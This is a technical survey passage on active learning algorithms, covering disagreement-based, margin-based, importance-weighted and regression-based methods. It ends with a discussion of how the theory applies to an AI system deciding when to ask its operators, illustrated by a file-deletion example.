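Katz-Samuels, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Algorithms for Agnostic Pool-based Active Classification*, construct a noise-free problem that shows how bad the waste can get. In one instance, the pool has 10,100 equally likely points, 100 of them "shared" and 10,000 "private". H contains the correct hypothesis, h₀, which labels every point −, and 10,000 rivals. Each rival labels all 100 shared points and one private point of its own +, and the rest −.

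A − label eliminates every rival at once if the point is shared, but only one if it is private. A learner that chose a shared point first would need one question. A learner that samples uniformly from DIS(V) asks about 100 on average before it reaches a shared point, because all 10,100 points are disputed and only about 1% of them are shared. CAL also asks about 100 when the points arrive in random order, as does a passive learner.

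Every rival disagrees with h₀ on at most 1% of the pool, but at every point some rival disagrees with h₀, so θ is 100. With m shared points and m² private ones, θ is m, roughly the square root of the pool's size. Katz-Samuels and colleagues stress that a better analysis wouldn't help, because any algorithm that chooses uniformly from the region of disagreement actually performs badly.

Their own algorithm chooses how often to ask about each point. Suppose it asks about point i with probability λᵢ, in a pool of n points. To keep the estimated error rates correct on average, it weights each answer by 1/(nλᵢ). The number of labels it needs to distinguish h from h* is then roughly proportional to

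(sum of 1/(n²λᵢ) over the points where h and h* differ) / (er(h) − er(h*))².

In the example, this quantity is 100 for every rival under uniform sampling. Splitting the label requests evenly between shared and private points lowers it to about 3.9. The learner doesn't know h* in advance, so it improves its choice of λ in rounds. The resulting label bound is never worse than the bounds based on θ, apart from logarithmic factors.

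The version with the best guarantee takes too long to compute. Katz-Samuels and colleagues tested a practical version, which relies on an ordinary fitting routine, on four two-class image problems. It did better than the disagreement-based methods they tested, although most of the curves come from single runs.

### Looking for the most informative question

A more familiar way to avoid useless questions is to ask about the inputs on which V is most evenly divided. Query by committee draws two hypotheses at random from V and asks for a label when they disagree. If a share q of V labels an input +, the learner asks about that input with probability 2q(1 − q), so it rarely asks about an input that only one hypothesis labels differently from the rest. Yoav Freund and colleagues showed in 1997 that this method can learn linear separators with exponentially fewer labels than passive learning, if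 the labels are noise-free and the distribution is suitable.

Price and Zhou give an example where this helps a lot. Suppose there are 1,024 hypotheses and 1,034 points. Hypothesis j labels only the j-th of the first 1,024 points +, and its labels on the last ten points encode j in binary. Every point is disputed, and if the points arrive in random order, CAL requests about 160 labels on average. But the labels of the ten binary points are enough to identify the correct hypothesis. At the start, a committee of two randomly drawn hypotheses disagrees about each binary point half the time and about each of the other points about once in 500 draws.

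A greedy learner always asks about the point that splits V most evenly. In the noise-free case, it needs at most about log N times as many questions as the best strategy, where N is the number of hypotheses V starts with. Suppose the best strategy always identifies the correct hypothesis within m questions. Even if every answer is the one most of V predicts, those m questions must eliminate all but one hypothesis, so at least one of them must eliminate about 1/m of V. The greedy learner can therefore always find a question that removes at least about 1/m of V, whatever the answer, and it finishes after on the order of m·log N questions. Price and Zhou credit this result to a 2004 paper by Dasgupta.

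Counting hypotheses can still mislead the learner when many of them are nearly identical. In the pool with shared and private points, 10,000 of the 10,001 hypotheses label a shared point +, so a committee almost never disagrees about it. The greedy rule doesn't favor shared points either, because in the worst case the label of either kind of point eliminates one hypothesis.

Dasgupta's *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* avoids this with the splitting index, which counts pairs of hypotheses. Only pairs that differ on more than ε of the inputs matter, since the learner doesn't need to choose between closer hypotheses. A question splits a set of pairs well if either answer breaks up a large share of them, meaning it eliminates at least one hypothesis from each. With ε at 0.1%, the pairs that matter in the pool are h₀ with each of its rivals, because any two rivals differ on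 only two points. A question about a shared point breaks up all 10,000 pairs whichever label comes back, while a question about a private point is only guaranteed to break up one.

The splitting index ρ is the fraction of hypothesis pairs that the learner can always split with one query, whichever pairs remain. The number of labels needed grows like 1/ρ, and no method can avoid this. For thresholds, ρ is a constant, so the number of labels grows like log(1/ε), where ε is the target error. For a very narrow interval, ρ can be as small as order ε, so the number of labels can grow like 1/ε.

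Good questions may also be rare. If only a share τ of inputs split the pairs this well, the learner has to search about 1/τ unlabelled inputs to find one. Price and Zhou point out that the guarantee comparing this approach with the best possible learner includes a factor of log(1/τ), which can be arbitrarily large.

### Asking close to the current boundary

For linear separators, a learner can use the geometry to tell which disputed inputs are informative. *Margin Based Active Learning* (Balcan, Broder and Zhang, 2007) analyses a learner that keeps one current separator and requests labels only for inputs in a band around it. The learner then fits a new separator to those labels, narrows the band and repeats.

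This band can be much thinner than the region of disagreement. On a sphere in p dimensions, the region of disagreement among separators within distance r of the correct one is a band with probability about 2.5√p·r, as we saw when calculating θ. But any one of these separators differs from the current separator only on two wedges, and in high dimensions nearly all of each wedge lies close to the boundary.

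With p = 10,000 and r = 0.1%, for example, the disputed band covers about 25% of the sphere. A band 50 times thinner covers only 0.5%, but it contains about 98% of the inputs on which any single rival at distance r differs from the current separator. Such a rival disagrees with the current separator on about 20% of the inputs in the thin band, compared with 0.4% in the whole disputed band. A learner that asks only in the thin band therefore needs far fewer labels to tell the two apart, but it accepts a small error on the disputed inputs it never asks about.

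*Active and passive learning of linear separators under log-concave distributions* (Balcan and Long, 2012) proves an exponential reduction in labels for separators through the origin when the distribution is nearly log-concave, a family that includes Gaussians. Its bound on the number of labels grows like p·log(1/ε), while the bound for disagreement-based methods grows like p^(3/2)·log²(1/ε), ignoring smaller logarithmic factors. For p = 10,000 and ε = 0.1%, the second bound is about 690 times the first, before constants. Both are upper bounds, so the actual difference could be smaller.

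### Asking only where a cautious predictor abstains

Most hypothesis classes have no margin. Zhang and Chaudhuri (2014), in *Beyond Disagreement-based Agnostic Active Learning*, replace the margin with a predictor that may abstain. They fix a small tolerance η and require that, for every hypothesis h in V, the predictor contradicts h on at most a fraction η of the inputs. They use the qualifying predictor that abstains least, and the learner requests labels only for inputs on which that predictor abstains.

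If η is zero, the predictor can't contradict any surviving hypothesis, so it abstains on exactly DIS(V), like the perfect selective classifier in the previous section. A small positive η lets it label a point even when a few unusual hypotheses disagree. Suppose V contains 1,000 hypotheses, each of which labels a different one of 1,000 points + and the rest −, so every point is in DIS(V). With η = 0.1%, the predictor can label every point −, since this contradicts each hypothesis on only one point. It then never abstains, so the learner requests no labels.

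The predictor comes from a linear program that chooses the probabilities of predicting +, predicting − and abstaining on each unlabelled input. The program minimizes the total probability of abstaining, subject to one constraint for each hypothesis in V. In a round that aims for an excess error of ε′, Zhang and Chaudhuri set η to ε′/64. If the predictor abstains on a share φ of inputs, the noise-free version of the round needs about d·φ/ε′ labels, up to logarithmic factors. For a disagreement-based learner, the probability of DIS(V), which is at least φ, replaces φ in this expression.

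The method works in the agnostic case and for any class of finite VC dimension, and its noise-free bound for linear separators matches Balcan and Long's. The result shows that a general learner can ask for labels in only part of the region of disagreement, but it doesn't provide a practical way to do so. With 1,000 inputs and d = 10, the linear program could have about 2 × 10²⁴ different constraints. For the same d, the sample-size formula requires more than 100 billion unlabelled inputs in a round that aims for an excess error of 10%.

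### Competing with the best possible learner

All these bounds depend on some measure of the problem, and none says directly how close the learner comes to the best anyone could do. Price and Zhou do make that comparison. Let m* be the smallest number of questions with which any learner could succeed on a given class and input distribution, whatever the labels, as long as some hypothesis has an error rate of at most ν. Their algorithm needs at most order

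(m* + log(1/δ)) · log(N/δ)

labels, where N is now the number of hypotheses needed to approximate every member of H to within ν. The m* in this bound is for a problem whose noise and target error differ from the user's by constant factors.

The algorithm is a noise-tolerant variant of the greedy learner. Each hypothesis has a weight, and a wrong prediction multiplies that weight by about 0.82 instead of eliminating the hypothesis. It also spreads its questions over many informative inputs, because if it always asked about the most informative one, an adversary could put the wrong labels there.

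When a group of near-identical hypotheses holds more than 80% of the weight, the algorithm halves the group's share while it chooses questions. In the pool with 10,000 rivals, this would give h₀ about half the weight, so a shared point would split the weight evenly.

Theorem 1.2 of the same paper shows that the logarithmic factor is hard to avoid. For some constant c, finding a strategy within a factor of c·log|H| of the optimum is NP-hard in general, even without noise. The proof uses set cover, the problem of choosing as few sets as possible that together contain every item. Each question rules out a particular set of hypotheses, and to confirm one hypothesis, a learner needs questions that together rule out all its rivals. A learner with unlimited computing time could still find the best strategy.

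The guarantee covers only almost noise-free problems, because ε has to be at least a constant multiple of ν, and that multiple is at least 27,000 where Price and Zhou give explicit constants. They also assume that the learner knows the input distribution and can request a label for any input. The running time grows with the number of hypotheses. *Near-Polynomially Competitive Active Logistic Regression* (2025) gives a simpler algorithm for a widely used model in which the probability of a + is a logistic function of the features. It needs at most a polynomial in m* labels, multiplied by d² and logarithmic factors.

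### What the simple rule has in its favour

A disagreement-based learner requests the label of every disputed input it meets and infers the other labels, so all the labeled inputs together form a fair sample, as we saw with CAL. It can therefore compare hypotheses by counting their mistakes, without weighting the examples.

A more selective learner relies heavily on a few answers. Suppose 40 of the 100 shared points have the wrong label, which is only 0.4% of the pool. h₀ is still the best hypothesis, with 40 mistakes against 61 for each rival. But a learner that treats one answer on a shared point as decisive has a 40% chance of discarding h₀. If an adversary can predict which point it will choose, the chance is 100%. Zhang and Chaudhuri note that methods based on binary search, including query by committee, are generally inconsistent in the agnostic case, meaning they can settle on the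 wrong hypothesis however many labels they get.

Weighting the answers corrects the bias but adds variance. In the design with equal numbers of questions on shared and private points, an answer on a private point counts 100 times as much as one on a shared point.

Katz-Samuels and colleagues show that selective learners can be made robust to noise, as do Zhang and Chaudhuri, and Hanneke's 2025 algorithm also treats some parts of the disputed region differently from others. So noise is a reason to be careful about selective questioning, but it doesn't rule it out. The simple rule's more lasting advantage is that it works for any class and needs only a fitting routine. Active Cover is a practical method that asks more selectively, but according to Katz-Samuels and colleagues, uniform sampling from the region could also achieve its proven label bound.

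### When undisputed inputs matter

Suppose one classifier has to work at k hospitals, each with its own data distribution, and we judge it by its error rate at the hospital where it does worst. Let ν be the lowest worst-case error rate that any hypothesis in H achieves. *Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning* (Zhang and Zhou, 2025) shows that in this kind of problem a learner may have to ask for labels on inputs where all hypotheses agree.

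The construction uses two hypotheses, h₁ and h₂. When ν = 10% and ε = 1%, h₁ is always right at hospital 1, and h₂ is wrong on 10% of patients there. At every other hospital, the two differ on 5% of patients, and h₁ is wrong on all of these. They agree on the other 95%, where both are wrong on either 3% or 7% of all the hospital's patients.

| Hospital | Error rate of h₁ | Error rate of h₂ |
|---|---|---|
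| Hospital 1 | 0% | 10% |
| Another hospital, 3% shared mistakes | 8% | 3% |
| Another hospital, 7% shared mistakes | 12% | 7% |

If the rate of shared mistakes is 3% at all the other hospitals, the worst error rate is 8% for h₁ and 10% for h₂, so the learner must return h₁. If the rate is 7% at even one of them, the worst error rate for h₁ rises to 12%, and the learner must return h₂. The disputed patients have the same labels in both situations, so a learner that requests labels only for those patients can't tell the two situations apart, however many labels it requests.

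When the learner compares two hypotheses on a single population, the mistakes they share cancel, as we saw with A². Shared mistakes don't cancel when there are several populations, because they help determine which population is worst for each hypothesis.

The learner needs about 290 labels from undisputed patients at one hospital to tell 3% from 7% with 95% reliability. If ε is 0.1%, the two possibilities in the construction are 4.8% and 5.2%, and it needs about 30,000 such labels. The learner has to check all the other hospitals too, because any of them could be the exception. Zhang and Zhou prove in general that when ν is at least 8ε, a learner that must return a member of H needs at least order kν/ε² labels in the worst case.

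Their algorithm for this setting has two stages. It first asks only about disputed inputs, until the surviving hypotheses are all within a distance of order ν of the best one. It then labels a random sample of undisputed inputs from each population, to measure the shared mistakes, and reuses those labels while it continues to ask about disputed inputs. Up to logarithmic factors, the total is of order

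θ·(d + k)·(log(1/ε) + ν²/ε²) + kν/ε²,

where θ is the largest disagreement coefficient among the populations.

Even with the additional questions, active learning can still need fewer labels than passive learning. For 10 populations with d = 100, θ = 5, ν = 5% and ε = 1%, ignoring constants and logarithms, the formula gives about 16,000 labels for disputed inputs and 5,000 for undisputed ones, compared with 66,000 for passive learning. When ε is at least 100ν, the shared mistakes are too rare to matter, and Zhang and Zhou's algorithm requests labels only for disputed inputs.

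The lower bound also depends on the learner having to choose a single hypothesis from H. In the hospital example, a rule that uses h₁ for the disputed patients at hospital 1 and h₂ for those at the other hospitals would have an error rate of at most 7% at every hospital, so the learner wouldn't need to measure the shared mistakes. Zhang and Zhou conjecture that a similar lower bound holds for some other problems even when the learner may combine hypotheses this way.

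## Can the method be run on real models?

A disagreement-based learner has to check whether any two hypotheses in V, the set of surviving hypotheses, differ on an input, but V is usually far too large to list. Without noise, the learner can check this with two calls to a fitting routine. With noise, each call has to find the hypothesis with the fewest errors, which is called empirical risk minimization (ERM). Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and colleagues (2017), in *Active Learning for Cost-Sensitive Classification*, note that ERM is NP-hard in most cases of interest, including linear separators.

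Wrong labels make the computation difficult because the learner doesn't know which ones to disregard. If five of 100 labels are wrong, a linear program can quickly check whether a line separates the two classes in any given set of 95. But there are about 75 million ways to choose the five to leave out.

Practical algorithms use an existing training program to fit hypotheses, such as one that grows decision trees. These programs usually minimise a smoother quantity than the number of errors, or follow rules of thumb, so they return a good hypothesis but not always the best one. The theorems assume that the program always finds the best hypothesis, and only experiments can show how much it matters when it doesn't.

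An algorithm must also use only fits that ordinary programs can compute. In the 2007 algorithm of Dasgupta and colleagues, every fit must agree with all the labels inferred so far, which may mean thousands of strict constraints. Later methods need at most one such constraint.

### Weighting the answers

In 2008, Beygelzimer and colleagues introduced a way to ask for labels selectively without distorting the data. When an input x arrives, the learner chooses a probability P and asks for the label with that probability. If it asks, it stores the example with weight 1/P. To estimate the error rate of a hypothesis h, it adds up the weights of the stored examples that h gets wrong and divides by the number of inputs seen, including those it didn't ask about.

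Suppose the learner asks for the label of x with probability P = 10%. If h is wrong on x, then x adds 1/P = 10 to the total when the learner asks and 0 when it doesn't, so it adds 1 on average. If h is right, x adds 0. On average, x therefore adds the same amount as it would if the learner always asked. This holds for any P above zero, because P · (1/P) = 1. P may depend on x and on all earlier answers, but not on the label of x itself.

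For example, a learner might see 1,000 inputs, always ask for the labels of the 100 nearest the boundary, and ask for each of the other labels with probability 10%.

| | Near the boundary | Elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Expected answers | 100 | 90 | 190 |
| Mistakes of h on all inputs | 30 | 18 | 48 |
| Expected mistakes among the answers | 30 | 1.8 | 31.8 |
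| The same mistakes, weighted | 30 | 18 | 48 |

Because the answers come mostly from hard inputs, h would appear to have an error rate of about 17% if they were not weighted. Weighting them corrects this, giving an estimate that averages 4.8%, the true rate.

The estimate is right on average, but a single run can be far off. In this example, the random choice of questions gives the estimate a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points. If P were 1% for inputs away from the boundary, the standard deviation would be 4.2 points, almost as large as the error rate. The learner therefore can't make P very small on inputs that matter for comparing good hypotheses.

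Weighted data also remain useful if the user later changes the hypothesis class. The data that CAL collects favour the best hypothesis in one H, so they may mislead a different learner. *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) explains that with importance weighting, the selection bias is known exactly because the learner sets the selection probabilities itself. The error estimate is therefore unbiased for any hypothesis, including those outside H.

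The weighted examples are not independent, because earlier answers affect the probability of asking for later labels. This makes the estimates harder to analyse than estimates from an ordinary random sample, and researchers are still working on the theory. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Sequential Decision Making* (2026) gives a new analysis of this kind of learner.

### Setting the probability from two fits

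The 2008 method still had to search a version space to set P. Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues (2010), in *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints*, removed that step. For the k-th input x, their algorithm does the following:

1. Find the hypothesis h with the lowest weighted error rate on the stored examples.
2. Find the hypothesis h′ with the lowest weighted error rate among those that give x the opposite label from h.
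3. Compute the gap G between the two error rates, and set P from G.
4. Ask for the label with probability P. If the answer arrives, store it with weight 1/P.

A small gap means that the data barely favour either label, so the learner always asks. A large gap means that the label is nearly settled, but P never reaches zero. In the version that Hsu used for experiments, P is 1 when G is at most √c + c, and otherwise

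P = c · ((1 + √(1 + 4G)) / (2G))², where c = C/(k − 1).

The constant C controls how cautious the learner is. With C = 8, which Hsu used for decision trees, the formula gives these probabilities:

| Gap G (percentage points) | P after 2,000 inputs | P after 20,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 18% |
| 10 | 48% | 4.8% |
| 20 | 14% | 1.4% |
| 40 | 4.3% | 0.4% |

The learner never removes a hypothesis, so if the best hypothesis h* looks bad after some unlucky answers, later answers can restore it.

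Beygelzimer and colleagues proved that after n inputs, the returned hypothesis has roughly the same error guarantee as a passive learner with n labels. Their proof also shows that P was at least 1/2 on every past input where the returned hypothesis and h* differ. So no label that affects the comparison between them has a weight above 2, which limits the variance.

The expected number of questions is at most about 2θνn plus a term of order θ√n, ignoring logarithmic factors. With θ = 5 and ν = 5%, the first term alone is half the inputs. Without noise, the first term is zero, but the √n term remains because the margin shrinks only as 1/√n.

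### Early tests with trees and support vector machines

In 2010 Beygelzimer and colleagues tested the algorithm with a standard decision-tree program. To get h′, they kept the tree h and changed the label of the leaf that contains x. Suppose the leaf holds 60 of 2,000 equally weighted examples, 57 of them labeled +. Changing the leaf's label to − raises its mistakes from 3 to 57, so G is 2.7 points, and by the table above the learner would still ask for the label of x. A different tree might label x as − with fewer added mistakes, so this shortcut can overestimate G and make the learner ask too rarely.

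The results depended heavily on the noise. On KDDCUP99, where the task is to recognise network attacks, the active learner needed far fewer labels than a passive learner that used the same program. It saved very little on distinguishing handwritten 3s from 5s, a noisier problem in these tests. Hsu repeated the comparison with support vector machines, which fit linear separators, and added the task of predicting income from census data. In this version, the active learner requested almost every label on the census and handwriting tasks and did no better than passive learning.

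Hsu also tried all ten digits with decision trees. The active learner requested a little over two thirds of the 60,000 labels, and the passive learner needed over 6,500 more labels than the active learner to reach an error rate of 17.5%. The savings were largest where the error rate was lowest, as the 2θνn term in the bound suggests.

Hsu's settings of C were much more optimistic than the theory allows, because the theoretical value would have made the learner request too many labels. Choosing C for a new problem is hard, since checking a setting uses labels the user is trying to save.

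### Keeping the inferred labels

Oracular CAL, which Hsu described alongside the weighted method, keeps inferred labels but doesn't require hypotheses to match them. It pools the requested and inferred labels and finds the hypothesis h with the fewest mistakes on the pool. It then finds the best hypothesis h′ that gives the new input x the opposite label. If the gap between their error rates is small, it requests the label of x. Otherwise it infers the label h(x) and adds it to the pool.

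Only the fit for h′ has a constraint, and it applies to a single input, x. A training program that accepts weights can enforce this constraint by adding x to the data with the opposite label and a very large weight. A wrongly inferred label does limited harm, because it is just one more mislabelled example in the pool. Hsu points out that a user can therefore reduce the margin with less risk than in the 2007 algorithm.

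When every inferred label matches h*, the inferred labels can only improve h*'s error rate relative to those of other hypotheses. If the teacher would have given a different label, using the inferred one removes a mistake from h* and adds one to any hypothesis that agreed with the teacher. This bias helps the learner find h*, but it also means error rates on the pool don't estimate true error rates.

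The proven label bound is slightly worse than the 2007 algorithm's. The main term is still 2θνn, but a smaller term now contains θ² instead of θ. Hsu had to use a wider margin because the hypotheses no longer have to agree on the inferred labels.

### Choosing probabilities inside the disputed region

Oracular CAL queries the label of every disputed input, and the 2010 weighted method queries nearly every one. Active Cover, from *Efficient and Parsimonious Agnostic Active Learning* (Huang et al., 2015), queries each disputed input x with a probability P(x) that varies between inputs, and weights the label by 1/P(x). It infers the labels of all other inputs.

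To choose P(x), it takes the current best hypothesis h₀ and solves an optimisation problem. It minimises the average of 1/(1 − P(x)), which rises steeply as P(x) approaches 1, subject to a limit for every hypothesis h in H:

E[1/P(x), counted only where x is disputed and h(x) ≠ h₀(x)] ≤ b(h).

The left side measures the variance of the estimated difference in error rate between h and h₀. The limit b(h) is higher for hypotheses that already look bad, because a rough estimate is enough to reject them. Another condition keeps P(x) above a small minimum on all disputed inputs.

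Suppose h differs from h₀ on 1% of inputs, all of them disputed, and P(x) has the same value P on all of these. The left side is 1%/P, so if b(h) is 5%, P must be at least 20%. If h looks much worse and b(h) is 20%, P can fall to 5%. When many hypotheses differ from h₀ on the same input, a high P(x) there helps satisfy many limits at once, so the solution concentrates label requests on such inputs.

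The problem has one unknown for every possible input and one constraint for every hypothesis, but its solution has a simple form:

P(x) = q/(1 + q), where q² = μ² + (total weight of the hypotheses that differ from h₀ on x).

Here μ is a small constant that enforces the minimum probability. The algorithm first gives every hypothesis a weight of zero. It then uses one fit to find the hypothesis whose limit is exceeded most, raises that hypothesis's weight, and repeats until no limit is exceeded by more than a small tolerance. The hypotheses with positive weight form the "cover". If μ is 0.1, P(x) is 9% where no hypothesis in the cover differs from h₀, 50% where those that differ have a total weight of 1, and 75% where their total weight is 9.

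Huang and colleagues give an example where this makes a large difference. As in Price and Zhou's example with 1,024 hypotheses, only a few inputs divide the hypotheses about evenly, and on the rest a single hypothesis differs from all the others. Given n inputs, Active Cover queries on the order of √n labels, while the earlier methods query on the order of n. For a million inputs, that is about 1,000 labels compared with a million, ignoring constant factors.

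### A comparison on 22 datasets

Huang and colleagues also ran the first broad experimental comparison of these methods. They used 22 two-class datasets, with between a thousand and a million examples each, and fitted linear models in a single pass over the data. The full version of Active Cover must store every past example, so they tested an approximation that keeps a fixed number of hypotheses in the cover. They also tested a version of Oracular CAL with a simpler margin.

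The experiments measured test error with between 10 and 10,240 labels and summarised each method by the area under its error curve, with the number of labels on a logarithmic scale. The table gives the average reduction in this area compared with passive learning at its default learning rate.

| Method | Best settings for each dataset | One setting for all datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Active Cover | 16.1% | 7.2% |
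| Oracular CAL | 15.9% | 9.5% |
| Importance weighting from 2010 | 14.7% | 8.6% |
| Passive learning | 9.5% | 7.2% |

Much of the improvement came from tuning, since passive learning also improved by 7.2% to 9.5% with a better learning rate. With one setting for all datasets, the best active method was only 2.3 points ahead of tuned passive learning, and Active Cover was level with it. The first column is less realistic, because a user can't normally find the best settings for a dataset without many extra labels. In these tests, the simpler rule of asking about every disputed input was at least as useful in practice as the more selective one.

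### Replacing error counts with squared error

Minimising the number of errors is hard because a small change in a hypothesis can suddenly turn a right answer into a wrong one. Squared error changes smoothly, and ordinary least squares minimises it exactly for linear functions. Regression-based methods, such as Zhu and Nowak's, therefore fit functions that predict a number and check the range of those functions' predictions for each new input.

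COAL, the method of Krishnamurthy and colleagues, does this for problems with many labels, where some mistakes cost more than others. It learns to predict the cost of choosing each label. It asks for the true cost of a label only if that label could still be the cheapest and the range of its predicted costs is wide. For a picture with three possible labels, the ranges might be:

| Label | Predicted cost | What COAL does |
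|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.05 to 0.30 | Asks |
| Dog | 0.20 to 0.60 | Asks |
| Lorry | 0.55 to 1.00 | Doesn't ask, since "cat" costs at most 0.30 |

The range for "lorry" is wide, but narrowing it wouldn't change the prediction. If the top of the range for "cat" were 0.15, COAL wouldn't make any queries about this picture.

To find the top of a range, the learner can add a made-up example that gives x a cost of 1. It raises the example's weight until the function fits the real answers as badly as the tolerance allows, then reads off the predicted cost of x. A made-up cost of 0 gives the bottom of the range. Suppose all the answers so far are for inputs that look identical to x, and their average cost is 0.4. Predicting g instead of 0.4 raises the mean squared error by (g − 0.4)², so with a tolerance of 0.01 the range runs from 0.3 to 0.5.

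The version of COAL with a full guarantee runs in polynomial time, but the number of fits grows like n⁵, which is 10¹⁵ for 1,000 inputs. Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore tested a fast approximation based on made-up examples and compared it with a passive learner that received every cost.

The 2017 experiments with COAL used two sets of ImageNet pictures, with 20 and 40 categories, and 781,000 Reuters news articles with 103 topics. COAL matched the passive learner's test cost with 8 to 32 times fewer queries. The number of examples with at least one query fell by a smaller factor, between 2 and 16. This second factor better reflects the effort saved when most of a labeler's work is reading the article or looking at the picture. On the 40-category pictures, two variants of COAL barely improved on passive learning. One queried either all labels or none for each example, and the other ignored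 whether a label could still have the lowest cost.

### When no regressor is exactly right

COAL's guarantee assumes that one of the available functions predicts the expected costs exactly. This is much stronger than assuming that H contains a good classifier. Suppose the true probability of a + follows a curve that crosses 1/2 once, at 0.4. A threshold at 0.4 is then the best possible classifier, but if the available functions are straight lines, none of them matches the curve.

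*Active Learning via Regression Beyond Realizability* (2025) replaces this assumption with a weaker one. Roughly, the best function in the class must lean towards the right label by a minimum margin that depends on how one-sided the true probabilities are. If the true probability of a + is 90% at some input, the best function may be allowed to give 60%. The paper includes an example where this condition holds but even approximate realizability fails.

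The weaker assumption requires a different algorithm. A learner that asks only about uncertain inputs fits its functions mainly to those inputs. If some function is exactly right, it remains the best choice however small the uncertain region becomes. If none is, the best choice can change as the region shrinks, just as the straight line that best fits a whole curve usually differs from the line that best fits a short piece of it. The 2025 algorithm therefore combines several classifiers, each used only in the region where it is confident, instead of narrowing a single version space to one final function. Its guarantees on accuracy and the number of labels requested match those of the earlier regression-based methods, and they also hold for more than two classes.

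Methods of this kind need a minimum width for the range, because two different probability functions usually differ at least slightly on almost every input. *Near-Polynomially Competitive Active Logistic Regression* says it is unclear how to define a region of disagreement for probabilities. Its algorithm scores each input by how much the predictions vary across hypotheses, and requests a label for the highest-scoring one. In experiments on logistic regression, it did better than existing active learning methods.

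### Neural networks

With a very flexible network class, nearly every input can be disputed, as Cohn and colleagues noted in 1994. If a network can fit any labelling of the examples so far plus a new input x, both of CAL's fits succeed, so CAL always queries the label of x. Noise-tolerant methods have the same problem. The network can change its prediction for x without making any more mistakes on the stored examples, so the gap G is zero and P is 1. In a regression-based method, the network can predict any value at x and still fit the earlier labels equally well, so the range of predictions is as wide as possible.

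With linear models that have many features, the method requests almost every label at first. The ImageNet pictures in Krishnamurthy and colleagues' tests had about 6,000 features each. With two labels, a linear separator can fit any labelling of 6,001 typical points with that many features, so CAL would request at least the first 6,001 labels. On the Reuters articles, COAL made almost every possible query for the first 256,000 or so. An article with a new word gets the widest possible range of predictions, because nothing in the data limits that word's effect. COAL became selective only after each word had appeared a few times. A large network can fit far more arbitrary labels than these linear models, so the method could reach the end of the dataset before becoming selective.

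Zhu avoids this difficulty by using networks large enough to approximate the true probabilities closely but small enough to fit with a reasonable number of labels. Under Tsybakov noise, the resulting algorithm, NeuralCAL, comes close to the best possible label complexity. Zhu also proves exponential label savings, without any condition on the noise, for a learner that may abstain. Both results apply to networks chosen to suit the problem, so they don't show that an ordinary, very large network would leave many inputs undisputed.

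Researchers still use the region of disagreement in theoretical work. For example, *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) uses it and the disagreement coefficient to analyse how a system can learn a reward function. But no experiments from 2025 or 2026 appear to apply an explicit disagreement rule to all the weights of a large network. The closest evidence is still the 2017 ImageNet test, in which COAL applied its rule only to linear functions of features from a pretrained network.

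## What does the theory offer a system that asks its operators?

An AI system that acts for people will sometimes face a case where its training data don't determine the right answer. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call the problem of detecting such cases inductive ambiguity identification. They want a system that asks its operators only in those cases.

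A well-known parable illustrates the problem. The US army built a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, and it did very well on the available pictures. But the pictures of Soviet tanks were all taken on sunny days and those of American tanks on cloudy days, and the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dark ones. Sorting by brightness fit the data as well as sorting by type of tank. A system that considered both rules would ask its operators about the first picture it saw of an American tank in sunshine.

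When a system asks its operators about a task, each possible reading of the task is a hypothesis, an operator's reply is a label, and the ambiguous cases are those on which the hypotheses disagree. Taylor and colleagues point to active learning and the disagreement coefficient θ as relevant work, but they consider the usual assumptions far too strong for general use.

### Eight rules for deleting files

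Suppose a system tidies a shared drive. It may delete a file only if the file has certain properties, but it doesn't know which ones. The three candidates are being old, being a duplicate, and being unmarked, meaning nobody has flagged the file as important. The true rule may require any subset of these, including none, so there are eight possible rules. There are also eight types of file, since a file can have or lack each property.

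If the true rule is "old and unmarked", the system can find it with three questions, each about a file that lacks exactly one property:

| File | Reply | What the system learns |
|---|---|---|
| Old and duplicate, but marked | Keep | The file must be unmarked |
| Old and unmarked, but not a duplicate | Delete | It needn't be a duplicate |
| Duplicate and unmarked, but new | Keep | It must be old |

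Only one rule fits all three replies, and it gives the answer for all eight types of file. Two replies would not have been enough, because they can distinguish at most four rules. CAL doesn't choose its questions, so it needs slightly more, averaging 3.8 if the eight types arrive in random order. It never asks more than seven, because every reply removes at least one of the eight rules.

The system deletes a file with all three properties without asking, because every rule allows it.

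### A property that no rule mentions

Now suppose that the true rule also forbids deleting files that are under a legal hold because a court case may require them. None of the eight rules mentions holds. When a held file is old, duplicate and unmarked, all eight rules allow deletion, so the system deletes it without asking. The disagreement test can't prevent this silent error.

Asking about a held file may not reveal the problem either. If the second file in the table were under a hold, the operator would reply "keep", and the system would conclude that a file must be a duplicate, as well as old and unmarked, to be deleted. That rule fits all three replies, so nothing would look wrong. The system would keep many files it could delete, and would still delete held files that have all three properties.

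If the designers had thought of legal holds, they could have added "not under a hold" as a fourth property. This would have doubled the number of rules to 16 but added only one well-chosen question. Including a property that might matter therefore takes few extra questions, but somebody has to think of it first. Otherwise the operators can find the problem only by checking some undisputed files too. If 2% of those files are under a hold, about 150 random checks have a 95% chance of including at least one.

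According to MIRI's talk *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), one of the main problems with the approach is that the real world won't be among the system's hypotheses, because "your hypotheses need to fit in your head".

### Two guarantees with different conditions

If the true rule is in H and the operators answer correctly, every label CAL infers without asking them is correct, even on unfamiliar inputs.

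For example, suppose every file in the first folder is unmarked. The operators tell the system to delete an old file that isn't a duplicate and to keep a new duplicate. Two rules for what to delete remain, "old" and "old and unmarked", and they agree on the whole folder. A passive learner might pick "old", make no mistakes in that folder, and then delete the first old marked file in the next one, whereas a system running CAL would ask the operators about that file.

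The guarantee that the system will ask few questions depends on which inputs arrive and in what order. With 30 properties there are about a billion possible rules, and 30 well-chosen questions are enough to find the right one. But if the right rule requires all 30 properties, and files with few properties arrive before files with many, the rules that fit the answers so far will disagree about each new type of file. The system could then ask roughly a billion questions.

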